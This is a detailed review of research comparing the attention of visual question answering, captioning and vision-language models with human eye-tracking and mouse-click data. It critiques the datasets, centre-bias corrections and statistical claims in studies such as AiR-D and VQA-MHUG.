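The model in the table below is UpDown, a 2018 VQA network that Chen and colleagues ran with two kinds of input. In their published code, object-based attention distributes its weights over 36 regions proposed by an object detector, and grid-based attention distributes them over a 7 by 7 grid.

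| Average AiR-E | Compare | Relate | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered correctly | 2.717 | 3.581 | 4.169 |
| People who answered wrongly | 1.856 | 2.380 | 2.032 |
| Object-based attention | 1.204 | 2.243 | 3.241 |
| Grid-based attention | -0.110 | 0.305 | 0.725 |

People who answered correctly scored higher than people who answered wrongly on all eight operations. Object-based attention also scored higher than grid-based attention on all eight. For grid-based attention, a score near zero means the relevant objects received about as much weight as an average spot in the image. Chen and colleagues think this confirms the poor results for attention on VQA-HAT, where the models also used a grid.

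Chen and colleagues conclude that people attend more accurately than models. This holds for UpDown when compared with all participants pooled, but on "query" its object-based attention scored well above that of the participants who answered wrongly. Another model they tested, MUTAN, scored 2.644 on "or" with object-based attention, against 2.429 for all participants together.

The gap between correct and wrong answerers is probably smaller than the table suggests. Most answers were right, so the map for a question's correct answerers usually combines more people than the map for its wrong answerers. Individual differences in gaze average out in a larger group, which lowers the map's standard deviation and raises the score. Bylinskii and colleagues' NSS scores also rose with the number of viewers. Comparing groups of equal size would be fairer.

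The difference is much smaller on another measure, how well people's gaze predicts that of others. Chen and colleagues found an AUC of 0.895 among people who answered correctly, 0.864 among those who answered wrongly and 0.872 between the two groups. People who were wrong therefore looked in mostly the same places as people who were right. However, AUC barely changes when somebody misses a single small object, even though that object can decide the answer. *Beyond Average* (2024), a study on predicting the gaze of individuals, gives examples from AiR-D. One observer found the nightstand that the question was about, while another searched the table instead and answered wrongly. In another pair, the observer who was wrong explored only the living room and never looked at the kitchen.

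The advantage of object-based attention comes partly from the measure. AiR-E gives higher scores for high values inside object boxes, and object-based attention can only put weight on regions that look like objects. The grid is also coarse for these questions, since each of its 49 cells covers 2 per cent of the image and all the relevant objects together cover at most 4 per cent. Random weights on the same 36 regions would show how much of the 3.241 score on query is due to the regions, but the published comparison has no such control.

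### Accurate attention and correct answers

If a model needs the relevant objects to answer, it should do better on questions where its attention falls on them. Chen and colleagues tested this by correlating AiR-E with performance across questions, separately for each operation. For people, performance was the share of correct answers, and the correlation ranged from 0.051 for filter to 0.329 for compare. For a model, performance was the score it gave the correct answer. The correlation for object-based attention in UpDown ranged from -0.022 for filter to 0.331 for query, and the correlation for grid-based attention ranged from -0.170 for relate to 0.237 for compare. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in performance between questions.

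Chen and colleagues infer that grid-based attention maps do not reflect how the model reaches its decisions, but the correlations are weak evidence for that. A map could show exactly what the model used and still have little relation to accuracy, for example because the model finds an object but fails to recognise it. UpDown's results on query operations fit this explanation. Its object-based attention had its highest AiR-E on them, but the correct answer's average score was 0.287, the lowest of the eight operations. Object size may lower the correlation further, because small objects allow higher AiR-E scores and are harder to recognise.

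### From the first second to the third

To see whether people follow the steps of a question in order, Chen and colleagues made a separate gaze map for each of the three seconds of viewing. In the first second, people's gaze matched the relevant objects relatively poorly. In the next, the match improved for every step, and most of all for the early ones. In the third, people who answered correctly moved on to objects from the later steps, while the gaze of those who answered wrongly became less accurate.

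Chen and colleagues compared this with three models that compute several attention maps for each question. In the Stacked Attention Network, which Das and colleagues had also tested, the first map already matched the objects of the fourth step, and the later maps added little. MAC was designed to reason in successive steps, but all its maps matched the third or fourth step best. A multi-head model showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that models tend to attend to the final objects from the start instead of reaching them step by step.

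The contrast is less clear than it sounds. The multi-head model computes its maps in parallel, so there is no reason to expect its first map to correspond to the first step. The steps also share objects. When a question compares the colours of a vase and a scarf, the final step involves the same two objects as the earlier steps. A person has to look at objects one after another, but a network receives the features of all regions at once, so it can use the jeans to identify the girl without a separate map for the jeans.

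### Two questions about the same image

AiR-D contains 299 images with at least two questions each, so it can be used to test how much a gaze map depends on the question. Chen and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the fixation maps for two questions about the same image. They also listed the five object categories that received the most gaze under each question and divided the number of categories on both lists by the number on either.

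| Viewing time | Rank correlation of the maps | Overlap of the top five categories |
|---|---|---|
| All three seconds | 0.709 | 0.605 |
| First second | 0.678 | 0.675 |
| Second second | 0.536 | 0.590 |
| Third second | 0.439 | 0.564 |

People read the question before they saw the image, so they knew what to look for. Their gaze maps still agreed at 0.709 with maps for a different question. An overlap of 0.605 means the two lists shared nearly four of their five categories. Much of a gaze map in VQA therefore reflects the image rather than the question, although the question's influence grows over the three seconds.

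The image centre explains part of the agreement in the first second, because every trial began with the eyes there. Fixation maps correlated at 0.47 with a central blob during that second and at 0.15 afterwards. Two maps that each correlate with the blob at 0.47 and have nothing else in common would correlate with each other at about $0.47\times0.47=0.22$. At 0.15, they would correlate at about 0.02, far below the 0.536 and 0.439 in the table. The blob was narrow, so a broader preference for the middle could explain somewhat more. The rest presumably comes from prominent objects that attract the eye whatever the question, and from pairs of questions about the same objects.

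The exact share due to the image is unknown. Estimating it would also require the rank correlation between two groups of people who answer the same question, but Chen and colleagues report agreement on the same question only as an AUC, which is on a different scale. The question would make very little difference to the overall map if two such groups agreed at 0.75, but a considerable difference if they agreed at 0.95. It is also unclear how much of the decline over time is due to the question, since people's gaze may become more varied even when the question stays the same.

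The overlap creates a problem for comparisons with models, similar to centre bias. A model could highlight the prominent objects in every image, whatever the question, and still agree well with human gaze. A suitable control would score the model's map for one question against the human map for another question about the same image. Only agreement above this control score suggests the model and the people respond to the question in similar ways.

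Later studies varied the order of question and image, with mixed results. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected people's answers to 960 questions from ten VQA benchmarks. When people could view the image for as long as they wanted, they were right 81.0 per cent of the time if they read the question first and 75.8 per cent if they read it afterwards. When the image appeared for only 80 milliseconds, generally too short for an eye movement, the figures were 68.7 and 66.9 per cent. Knowing the question helped more when people had time to move their eyes, although those who saw the image first also had to rely on memory. Gaze concentrated on relevant regions when the question came first and was diffuse when it came second. The gaze finding comes from webcam recordings of 20 people, which Kang and colleagues call coarse and preliminary.

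*Which Experimental Design is Better Suited for VQA Tasks?* (2024) used an eye tracker to compare three orders of showing the image and the question, and found similar gaze across all three for the same type of question. In one order, people saw the image, then the question, then the image again, and the analysis used only the second viewing. They already knew the question by then, so the similarity in that case does not show that the question has no effect on gaze.

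### Replacing the model's attention

Correlations cannot show whether a model's answers depend on its attention, so Chen and colleagues replaced the attention weights in a trained UpDown model and left the rest of the network unchanged. Random weights lowered its accuracy by 7.39 percentage points, while weights that favoured the relevant objects raised it by 8.00 points.

The better weights came from the GQA annotations, not human gaze. Each of the model's regions got a weight based on its overlap with the boxes of the relevant objects. The test therefore shows that this model answers better when it attends to the annotated objects, but not that a map of where people looked would help. A gaze map would probably be less specific, given how much gaze has in common across questions.

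The annotations also locate the relevant objects for the model. For the question about the bag, the procedure looks up the girl, the jeans and the bags in the scene graph. A model that receives the resulting weights no longer has to search for these objects, which is the part of the task where people who answered wrongly often failed.

Chen and colleagues call the two results a lower and an upper bound on performance, but neither is a strict limit. Weights concentrated on a misleading object could lower performance more than random weights, which still give some weight to the relevant regions. Weights that include an object's surroundings, for instance, might work better than the annotated ones. Still, the test provides direct evidence that attention affects this model's answers, which the weak correlations could not provide. Chen and colleagues also trained models on annotated attention,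 as covered under training below.

### Right answers with misplaced attention, and the reverse

Chen and colleagues searched the answers of models they had trained this way for correct ones with an AiR-E below 1 and wrong ones with an AiR-E above 2.5. One correct answer with misplaced attention was to a question about a bowl. Paper bowls are rare, so a model can often guess a bowl's material without examining it. In another case, the model attended to the wrong boys, but they were not wearing glasses either, so the answer was still right. In a third, brightly coloured boxes drew most of the attention away from the shelf behind them, but the model presumably got enough information from the small weight the shelf received.

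The wrong answers had different causes. Answering one question required attending to both a van and some people with a bag. One model's attention missed the van, and another's missed the people. Both could still score well on average despite lacking half of the evidence. On a question about a policeman, the models attended to the right place but did not recognise what was there.

Both kinds of mismatch also occur in newer vision-language models. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between how concentrated LLaVA-1.5's attention was and whether its answer was correct. In about 15 per cent of the wrong answers examined, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. The model could attend only to a chair and still answer "no" when asked whether there was one. In about 22 per cent of the correct answers, attention was scattered. Most of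 these answers were to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy, which have no single relevant object.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' attention with regions that people had marked as evidence. In the deeper layers of several vision-language models, these regions received more attention than the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues then darkened the parts of the image that received less attention in those layers and asked the question again. Across eight models and four tasks that involve reading text in images, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points. Four of the models had to use attention from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. The four that used their own attention gained 5.5 points, which suggests that their attention had located evidence they did not fully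 use the first time.

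## VQA-MHUG: gaze on both the question and the image

VQA models assign weights to the words of a question as well as to regions of the image, but VQA-HAT and AiR-D record attention to images only. For *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) tracked people's eyes as they read each question and then looked at the image. They compared the recordings with the attention of five VQA models and concluded that models would answer more accurately if their attention to the question were more like people's.

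### Three recordings for each question

The 49 participants were 19 to 35 years old and spoke advanced English, including eight native speakers. The eye tracker took 2,000 measurements per second, with an average error of 0.62 degrees. Participants saw the question first and then the image, each for as long as they wanted, whereas AiR-D limited image viewing to three seconds.

The 3,990 question-image pairs come from the VQAv2 validation set. Sood and colleagues looked for questions that are easy for people and hard for models. They selected pairs across levels of difficulty and twelve question types, such as counting, colour and reading text in the image. They measured difficulty with MFB and MCAN, two of the models they later tested. Three people saw each pair, and the average of their blurred fixation maps became the human attention map.

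To check the maps, Sood and colleagues used them to mask 300 images, leaving only the regions where people had looked. Two new participants answered 62.43 per cent of the questions correctly from the masked images, compared with 63.87 per cent for people who saw the full images. The maps therefore keep most of the evidence. However, two people and 300 images yield at most 600 answers, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true loss could be several points. The check also had no control mask, such as a central disc of the same area, so it is unclear how much the exact location of the gaze mattered.

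### Mouse maps as a substitute for gaze

Sood and colleagues also compared their maps with three older datasets. They showed participants 195 extra items from AiR-D, and their selection already shared 410 question-image pairs with VQA-HAT and 1,134 with SALICON. In SALICON, online workers had no question to answer and moved a mouse over blurred photographs to wherever they wanted to look. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the agreement that remains after removing the centre, calculated by applying the partial correlation formula to the published averages.

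| Compared with VQA-MHUG gaze | Method | Rank correlation | Own correlation with the centre | Centre removed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other VQA-MHUG participants | Gaze | 0.769 | 0.473 | 0.70 |
| AiR-D | Gaze | 0.710 | 0.523 | 0.62 |
| SALICON | Mouse | 0.634 | 0.479 | 0.53 |
| VQA-HAT | Mouse | 0.612 | 0.339 | 0.54 |
| A blob in the image centre | None | 0.473 | | |

Gaze recorded with a headset in a different laboratory agrees with VQA-MHUG better than either set of mouse maps does. Centre bias does not explain the difference, which remains in the last column. The comparison is not entirely fair to the mouse maps, because each row uses different images and the SALICON workers were not given a question. The VQA-HAT maps also contain many tied cells, which lower a rank correlation.

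Noise between workers lowers the VQA-HAT figure further. Das and colleagues found that two workers agreed with each other at only 0.623, so a correlation of 0.612 with gaze is about as high as one worker's agreement with another. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if neither set of maps contained noise:

$$\frac{0.612}{\sqrt{0.769\times 0.623}}\approx 0.88$$

This assumes that the comparison used single workers' maps. If it used the average of three workers, the estimate falls to about 0.77. Either way, mouse maps made to answer a question capture much of what gaze captures, but averaging more workers' maps would probably not eliminate the remaining difference.

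Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Saliency Revisited*, tested this on 700 photographs with both mouse and eye-tracking data. Adding mouse users beyond 40 or 50 brought little improvement. Even 90 mouse users did not predict the fixation map as well as the 15 eye-tracked viewers did, although those viewers had an advantage because the map was made from their own fixations. Mouse users also systematically favoured moving objects over faces, while the eye-tracked viewers did the opposite and looked more at text.

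Tavakoli and colleagues then ranked eight saliency models on mouse data and on gaze data. The rankings from mouse and gaze data on the same photographs correlated at 0.73, while rankings from gaze on two different sets of photographs correlated at 0.95. Both figures are uncertain because there were only eight models, but Tavakoli and colleagues advise against comparing models on mouse data alone. The interface used to collect mouse data also makes some difference. In *BubbleView* (2017), people clicked to reveal small circles of a blurred image, and the clicks of 12 people predicted fixations with an NSS of 2.61, compared with 2.52 for SALICON's online mouse movements.

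Mouse maps are therefore good enough to show roughly which objects people consider relevant, but they are a poor basis for deciding which of two similar models is closer to human gaze.

### Attention from five different designs

The five models won or came second in the annual VQA competition between 2017 and 2020. Four receive the image as a set of regions from an object detector, while the fifth, a second version of MCAN, receives it as a regular grid. The table gives accuracies for the whole VQAv2 validation set and correlations for the VQA-MHUG questions.

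| Model | Image input | Accuracy | Agreement on images | Agreement on question words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | Grid | 70.24% | 0.509 | -0.059 |
| MCAN, regions | Regions | 67.24% | 0.602 | -0.042 |
| Pythia | Regions | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | Regions | 65.91% | 0.582 | -0.132 |
| MFB | Regions | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

Each design required a different way of extracting attention. Pythia and MFB first compute weights for the words, use them to summarise the question, and then compute weights for the image with the help of that summary. Sood and colleagues could take both sets of weights directly. BAN computes a single table $B$ with a weight for every pair of a word $i$ and a region $j$, so they summed over regions to get the weight of a word, and over words to get the weight of a region:

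$$w_i=\sum_j B_{ij},\qquad r_j=\sum_i B_{ij}$$

MCAN is a transformer with many layers. Sood and colleagues did not use the weights inside those layers. They used the weights from a final step, which condenses the word vectors into one vector and the image vectors into another. By then, the layers have mixed information between positions. *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same network, cites evidence that a word's contribution to its own position declines quickly after the first layer. This mixing may partly explain the near-zero text agreement of both MCAN versions, so that result does not show that MCAN ignores the words people look at.

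### How region boxes can raise the score

All five models scored above the central blob's 0.473 on images, and the highest score was 78 per cent of the agreement between people. But the most accurate model agreed with people least. The two versions of MCAN differ by 0.093, more than the range among the four models that use regions. Chance variation in training doesn't explain this difference, because Sood and colleagues averaged nine training runs of each model and the scores varied little between runs.

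The boxes themselves probably account for some of the gap. To turn region weights into a map, Sood and colleagues assigned each weight to its box after dividing it by the size of the box. If overlapping boxes add up, the value at position $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{r:\,x\in B_r}\frac{a_r}{|B_r|}$$

where $a_r$ is the weight of region $r$ and $|B_r|$ the area of its box. Suppose an image has 16 cells, and the detector proposes a wall covering 8 cells, a table covering 4 of those, and a cup covering 1 cell of the table. A model with no preference gives each box a weight of one third. The cup's cell then gets $\tfrac13(\tfrac18+\tfrac14+1)\approx0.46$, the rest of the table about 0.13, the rest of the wall about 0.04, and everything else zero. The map peaks on the cup, where a person would quite likely look, although the model did not favour it. A grid model with no preference produces a flat map.

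Like AiR-D, the study has no control with random or equal weights on the same boxes. It also does not correct the models' scores for centre bias. Christian and colleagues later made this correction for the four captioning models they trained, and found that all four still agreed with gaze more than centre bias could explain.

Results from newer models also suggest that the image input matters. Xing and colleagues found that the choice of image encoder significantly affected where vision-language models focused (p = 0.0008), but the size of the language model had no significant effect (p = 0.121).

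### Agreement on question words

Agreement on the question was much lower, ranging from -0.132 for BAN to 0.251 for Pythia. These numbers are hard to judge because Sood and colleagues report no human ceiling for the question words. They also don't control for word length, so some of Pythia's 0.251 could come from a preference for long words.

Low agreement is not necessarily a fault. A reader can take in "how many" at a glance, but a model may need to give those words a large weight because they determine that the answer is a number. The score for a single short question is also mostly noise, since the rank correlation of two random orders of six words has a standard deviation of 0.45. Averages over thousands of questions are reliable, but the next analysis uses the scores of single questions.

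### Text agreement as a predictor of correct answers

Sood and colleagues asked whether a model is more likely to be right on questions where its attention agrees with human gaze. VQAv2 scores an answer by comparing it with those of ten annotators. Each match adds 0.3, up to a maximum of 1. Because the steps are uneven, Sood and colleagues used ordinal logistic regression, which treats the scores as ordered levels. In its usual form, with $Y$ for the score, $T$ for text agreement and $I$ for image agreement,

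$$\log\frac{P(Y>k)}{P(Y\le k)}=\beta_1T+\beta_2I+\beta_3TI-\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the threshold for level $k$. The product $TI$ allows the effect of text agreement to depend on image agreement. The table gives the t-values, which measure how clearly each effect differs from zero. Sood and colleagues express the effects for a decrease in agreement, so a negative value means that lower agreement goes with fewer correct answers.

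| Agreement on | MCAN, grid | MCAN, regions | Pythia | BAN | MFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | -4.60 | -5.50 | -2.83 | -2.20 | -3.32 |
| Image | -8.32 | 0.21 | -1.83 | -3.62 | -0.05 |
| Text and image combined | -8.33 | 0.05 | -1.81 | 0.53 | -0.21 |

Text agreement is a significant predictor for all five models. Sood and colleagues count image agreement as significant for three, including Pythia, but Pythia's value of 1.83 is below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96.

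A clear effect can still be very small. In an ordinary regression, the share of the variation that a predictor explains on its own is roughly $t^2/(t^2+n)$. Sood and colleagues excluded 74 questions for technical reasons, leaving 3,916. With that sample, the share is about 0.8 per cent for the largest text effect and 0.1 per cent for the smallest. Noise in the single-question correlations weakens the measured relation, so the true effect may be somewhat larger.

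The combined term makes the effect of text agreement harder to interpret for the grid version of MCAN and for Pythia. When a regression includes a product, $\beta_1$ describes the effect of text agreement only where image agreement is zero, unless the variables were centred first. Typical image agreement was 0.51 for the grid version of MCAN and 0.58 for Pythia, so the t-values for text may not reflect the effect of text agreement on a typical question. The combined term is negligible for the other three models.

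### Would more human attention raise accuracy?

Sood and colleagues concluded that making attention to text more human-like "will improve performance" in all five models. The regression cannot establish this, because the type of question may affect both accuracy and how closely the model's attention agrees with human gaze. In their 2023 paper, the grid version of MCAN answered 86 per cent of questions about the presence of an object correctly, but only 42 per cent of questions that require reading text in the image. If its text attention also matched human gaze better on the presence questions, agreement would predict accuracy over the whole dataset even if it had no effect on accuracy within either type. Sood and colleagues had labelled every question by type, but did not include these labels in the regression.

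A comparison between the models does not support the conclusion either. Across the five models, the rank correlation between accuracy and agreement with human gaze is -0.2 for the text and zero for the image. Five models are too few to rule out a relation, but the two most accurate ones had text attention unlike that of people.

Testing the claim requires changing a model's attention. Sood and colleagues did this in 2023 with MULAN, a modified grid version of MCAN. Its weights for the words come from a network trained on gaze recordings and the output of a cognitive model of reading, and its weights for the image come from a network that predicts where people look within three seconds. MULAN multiplies the attention scores by these weights in one early layer for the question and one for the image.

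| Human-like weights added | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| None | 70.06% |
| Question only | 70.09% |
| Image only | 70.03% |
| Question and image | 70.28% |

The question-only version tests the 2021 conclusion most directly. It gained 0.03 points, equivalent to about 65 more correct answers in over 200,000. Adding both kinds of weights gained 0.22 points, which was statistically significant. On a separate test set, adding both gained 0.33 points, but this depended on the choice of layers. Four of the seven combinations that Sood and colleagues tried there did worse than the unmodified network.

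Even the 0.22 points may not come from the human-like part of the weights. Random weights, or weights based on word length, might have helped as much, and the experiment did not include them. The network that supplies the word weights also continues to learn during VQA training, so its output may drift away from human reading. And in the published formula, the human weight of a word multiplies all the scores that this word assigns to others:

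$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\alpha_i\,q_iK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

A larger $\alpha_i$ concentrates the attention from word $i$, but it does not directly increase the attention that word $i$ receives, as agreement with gaze would require. A better test would measure whether agreement with gaze rises along with accuracy. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) sets both as goals for a vision-language model trained on recorded fixations.

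### Why 0.26 and 0.60 do not measure progress

The best model's agreement with people was 0.26 in the 2016 study of VQA-HAT and 0.60 in the 2021 study of VQA-MHUG. This increase does not necessarily mean that model attention became more human, because the studies used different human data and different kinds of models. The 2016 study compared models with mouse maps, whose noise and tied cells lower every score, while the 2021 study used averaged gaze maps. Agreement between people was 0.623 for the mouse maps and 0.769 for the gaze maps. The 2016 models also used a grid, while the model that scored 0.60 used region boxes.

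Comparing only grid models and dividing their scores by the agreement between people reduces the difference to 42 per cent in 2016 against 66 per cent in 2021. Some of that could be real progress, but the standards are unstable across studies. Das and colleagues found a correlation of 0.458 between the VQA-HAT maps and a central blob. Sood and colleagues found 0.339 for the same maps, using a subset of the images and possibly a blob of a different width. No model was involved in this difference of 0.12. Later VQA-HAT scores for vision-language models range from about -0.20 to 0.25 and do not show a steady rise.

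The 410 question-image pairs with both mouse and gaze maps would allow a proper comparison. Researchers could run the 2016 and 2021 models on these pairs, extract attention the same way and apply the same correction for centre bias.

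## Vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 against eye tracking

In 2026, Christian and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison than the VQA studies of 2016 and 2021. They trained four captioning models on the same data, varying only the architecture, and compared them with the gaze of 49 people who did the same two tasks on the same images. They also scored two large vision-language models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, and many simple baselines.

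### Two encoders and two decoders

Each captioning model has an encoder, which turns the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of feature vectors, and a decoder, which writes the caption word by word. The encoder is either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT). The decoder is either a Transformer or a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that carries a running summary of the caption from one word to the next. Before each word, the LSTM decoder computes one set of weights over the grid's 196 cells. The Transformer decoder computes 32 sets because it has four layers with eight attention heads each.

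The 200 photographs come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and each shows at least one person. In the description task, 22 participants said aloud what the scene contained. In the social task, 27 others picked a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The models first learned scene description from about 414,000 captions. Christian and colleagues then trained them further for the social task on 3,299 captions from 17 additional people.

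The models with an LSTM decoder reached 81 to 89 per cent of the human ceiling, and those with a Transformer decoder reached 47 to 74 per cent. The LSTM decoder scored higher with either encoder, in both tasks and on five further measures of agreement. The choice of decoder explained 43 per cent of the variance in participants' average agreement with the models, and the choice of encoder 9 per cent.

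Besides computing attention differently, the decoders differ in size and depth, which Christian and colleagues acknowledge may account for some of the gap. The Transformers have 27 to 28 million parameters in four layers, while the LSTMs have 14 to 21 million in one. They also trained only one network of each kind. Their tests over images show that these four networks differ, but a second training run could produce a larger or smaller gap.

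### Almost equal weights everywhere

The two models with almost flat attention, which agreed best with human gaze, are the ones with LSTM decoders. Christian and colleagues measured flatness with the normalized entropy of the attention weights $a_i$:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}a_i\ln a_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 1 when every cell has the same weight and 0 when one cell has all the weight, and $196^H$ is the equivalent number of cells in use. Both LSTM models had an entropy of about 0.999. The Transformer models used the equivalent of 91 to 148 cells, still several times as many as human gaze.

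An entropy of 0.999 leaves little room for selection. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, then for nearly flat maps

$$1-H\approx\frac{c^2}{2\ln 196}$$

which gives a $c$ of about 0.10. A typical weight therefore differs from an equal share by only a tenth. If the weights for each single word are equally flat, the decoder receives something close to the plain average of all the image features, and the order of the cells, which is all that rank correlation measures, has little effect on the caption. The published maps are averages over all the words of a caption, so the weights for individual words may be sharper. Replacing the LSTM's weights with exactly equal ones, much as Chen and colleagues replaced the weights of UpDown, would show whether the captions depend on them.

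Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may score well because people explore a new image before they speak, and a map that covers more of the image includes these exploratory fixations. But flatness alone cannot raise a rank correlation, so the LSTM maps must also have ranked image regions more like the human gaze data did. Much of that closer match comes from the centre of the image.

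The LSTM maps also changed little with the task. For the same photograph, the average human maps in the description and social tasks correlated at 0.66, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 for the LSTM models and 0.34 and 0.35 for the Transformer models. Christian and colleagues correctly describe the Transformers as more task-differentiated, but the LSTMs were closer to the human figure. The comparison is also slightly uneven. The participants differed in their instructions, whereas each model was trained further between the two tasks, so its two maps come from different versions of the network and don't show how one network responds to a new instruction.

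### Centre, edges and people

Christian and colleagues corrected every map for centre bias with a partial correlation. For each photograph, they controlled for the average of all participants' fixations on the other 199, an average that contains no information about that photograph. In the description task, for example, the correction lowered CNN-LSTM's correlation from 0.222 to 0.109 and the ceiling from 0.248 to 0.203, so the model's share of the ceiling fell from 89 to 54 per cent.

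The table gives all scores as percentages of the human ceiling. It comes from a supplementary analysis in which the uncorrected scores of the Transformer models differ from the main results by up to about one point.

| Map compared with gaze | Description | Description, centre removed | Social | Social, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| ViT-LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
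| CNN-Transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| ViT-Transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66 | 32 | 76 | 54 |
| Average fixation map | 94 | -3 | 74 | -2 |
| GBVS (saliency) | 92 | 21 | 76 | 20 |
| Itti-Koch (saliency) | 42 | 41 | 37 | 35 |
| Spectral residual (saliency) | 77 | 72 | 68 | 60 |
| Edges | 80 | 66 | 67 | 53 |
| Brightness | -12 | -9 | -15 | -13 |
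| Outlines of people | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |
| Blobs on faces | 79 | 54 | 87 | 67 |

In the description task, the average fixation map reached 94 per cent of the ceiling, more than any of the four trained models. The average map correlated at 0.55 with CNN-LSTM's maps and at 0.93 with those of GBVS, so the GBVS maps were almost centre maps.

After the correction, CNN-LSTM is no longer the best of the four architectures in the description task, and its lead over CNN-Transformer is no longer significant. The LSTM's advantage remains significant in the other three comparisons. The CNN encoder's advantage is less robust. With an LSTM decoder, it reverses in the description task and almost disappears in the social task. The conclusion that CNNs match human gaze better than vision transformers therefore depends partly on the CNNs' bias toward the middle of the image.

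Two programs that use no information about objects also do well. Spectral residual marks the parts of a photograph whose fine structure is unusual, and the edge map marks sharp changes in brightness. After the correction, both scored higher than all four captioning models in the description task.

Molmo is the exception among the networks, since it kept nearly all of its agreement in the description task. Its maps did resemble those of spectral residual, with a correlation of 0.56, so some of its success could come from edges and texture. The partial correlation formula gives a rough estimate of how much:

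$$\frac{0.234-0.56\times0.191}{\sqrt{(1-0.56^2)(1-0.191^2)}}\approx0.16$$

Molmo's original correlation with gaze was 0.234, so about two thirds would remain. The estimate uses published averages and does not also remove centre bias, but it suggests that Molmo's map reflects some content of the photograph that simple image statistics do not capture. Qwen3.5 lost half its agreement in the description task. Its coarse 8 by 8 grid makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between the two models comes from what they attend to.

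In the social task, an outline of the people in the photograph reached 98 per cent of the ceiling, and 92 per cent after the correction, more than any model. Human annotators drew the outline, and it does not show what anyone in the photograph is paying attention to, which is what participants had to work out. A model could therefore match gaze almost as well as another participant does by finding the people and ignoring the question. Controlling for the outlines as well as the centre would show whether any model did more than that, but the study did not do this.

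Centre bias is just as troublesome when researchers compare the order of fixations. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) examined networks that classify small photographs by looking at one patch after another. Always looking at the centre scored high on common measures of similarity to human eye movements. The most accurate network classified 65.3 per cent of the photographs correctly, but scored only 0.006 on a corrected measure that gives zero for always looking at the centre.

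Which architecture looks more human also depends on the human data. Christian and colleagues used the same attention maps to predict brain scans of eight people who had viewed about 1,000 photographs. The CNN encoder predicted the scans better than the vision transformer with both decoders, and the choice of decoder made no overall difference. The maps predicted parietal cortex worst, although neuroscientists associate that region with deciding where to attend. The participants kept their eyes on the centre and judged whether they had seen each photograph before, so their task had little in common with captioning.

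### The best of 784 heads

For each model, Christian and colleagues selected the attention head that agreed best with human fixations. They had 32 heads to choose from in each of their own Transformer models, 128 in Qwen3.5 and 784 in Molmo. They repeated the selection five times, each time scoring the selected head on a different held-out fifth of the photographs.

For the study's own Transformer models, the same attention head was chosen all five times in both tasks. For Molmo in the social task, one head was chosen only three times, but the two best heads differed by less than 0.001. Choosing and scoring the head on the same photographs would have raised a correlation by at most 0.003, so chance explains almost none of the reported agreement. A model with 784 heads is still more likely than one with 32 to contain a head whose attention resembles human gaze, and cross-validation does not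 remove that advantage.

Cross-validation also does not show that the chosen head matters to the output. The head was selected for its similarity to human gaze, so the result shows only that Molmo contains a head whose attention weights resemble gaze on new photographs. That head could have little effect on the rest of the network. Testing this requires an intervention, such as setting the head's output to zero and checking whether the caption changes.

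Two studies of other vision-language models tested attention heads by switching them off. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by their measured causal effect on a task. Switching off the highest-ranked heads reduced the accuracy of locating objects far more than switching off the same number of low-ranked ones. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off single heads made no significant difference for most samples, because information about the image reaches the text through many heads at once.

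If Molmo works the same way, its caption might stay the same without the gaze-like head even if that head contributes to it. A better test would switch off large random groups of heads and compare the groups that include the gaze-like head with those that don't.

### Asking a model where people look

Researchers cannot access the attention weights of models that companies offer only through an interface. They can still prompt such a model for the coordinates of places where people would look. The answer is a prediction about people, and it could be accurate even if the model used quite different parts of the image.

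In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) used eye-tracking glasses to record ten students as they looked at 33 scenes for ten seconds each. They then asked GPT-4o for 20 to 25 weighted points per scene and blurred the points into a map. They repeated this with Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Claude.

| Model | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|
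| Gemini Pro | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Claude | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Wang and Vallejo compare these scores with chance, but not with a map that simply favours the centre of the image. Such a map reached an AUC of 0.78 on the photographs of Bylinskii and colleagues and 0.81 on those of Agrawal and colleagues. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Wang and Vallejo counted every place above a low threshold on the human map as fixated. Still, their scores could come largely from a preference for the centre. They also did not measure a human ceiling.

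The result is harder to interpret because the prompt included instructions to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and readable text, and to apply a mild centre bias. These instructions are a fair summary of what researchers already know about gaze, so the experiment tests whether a model can follow them and find the listed things. Wang and Vallejo see the agreement as consistent with a human-like tendency to look at threats, but putting points on hazards is no evidence of that tendency when the models were instructed to give hazards high weights.

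### The same scene with two different goals

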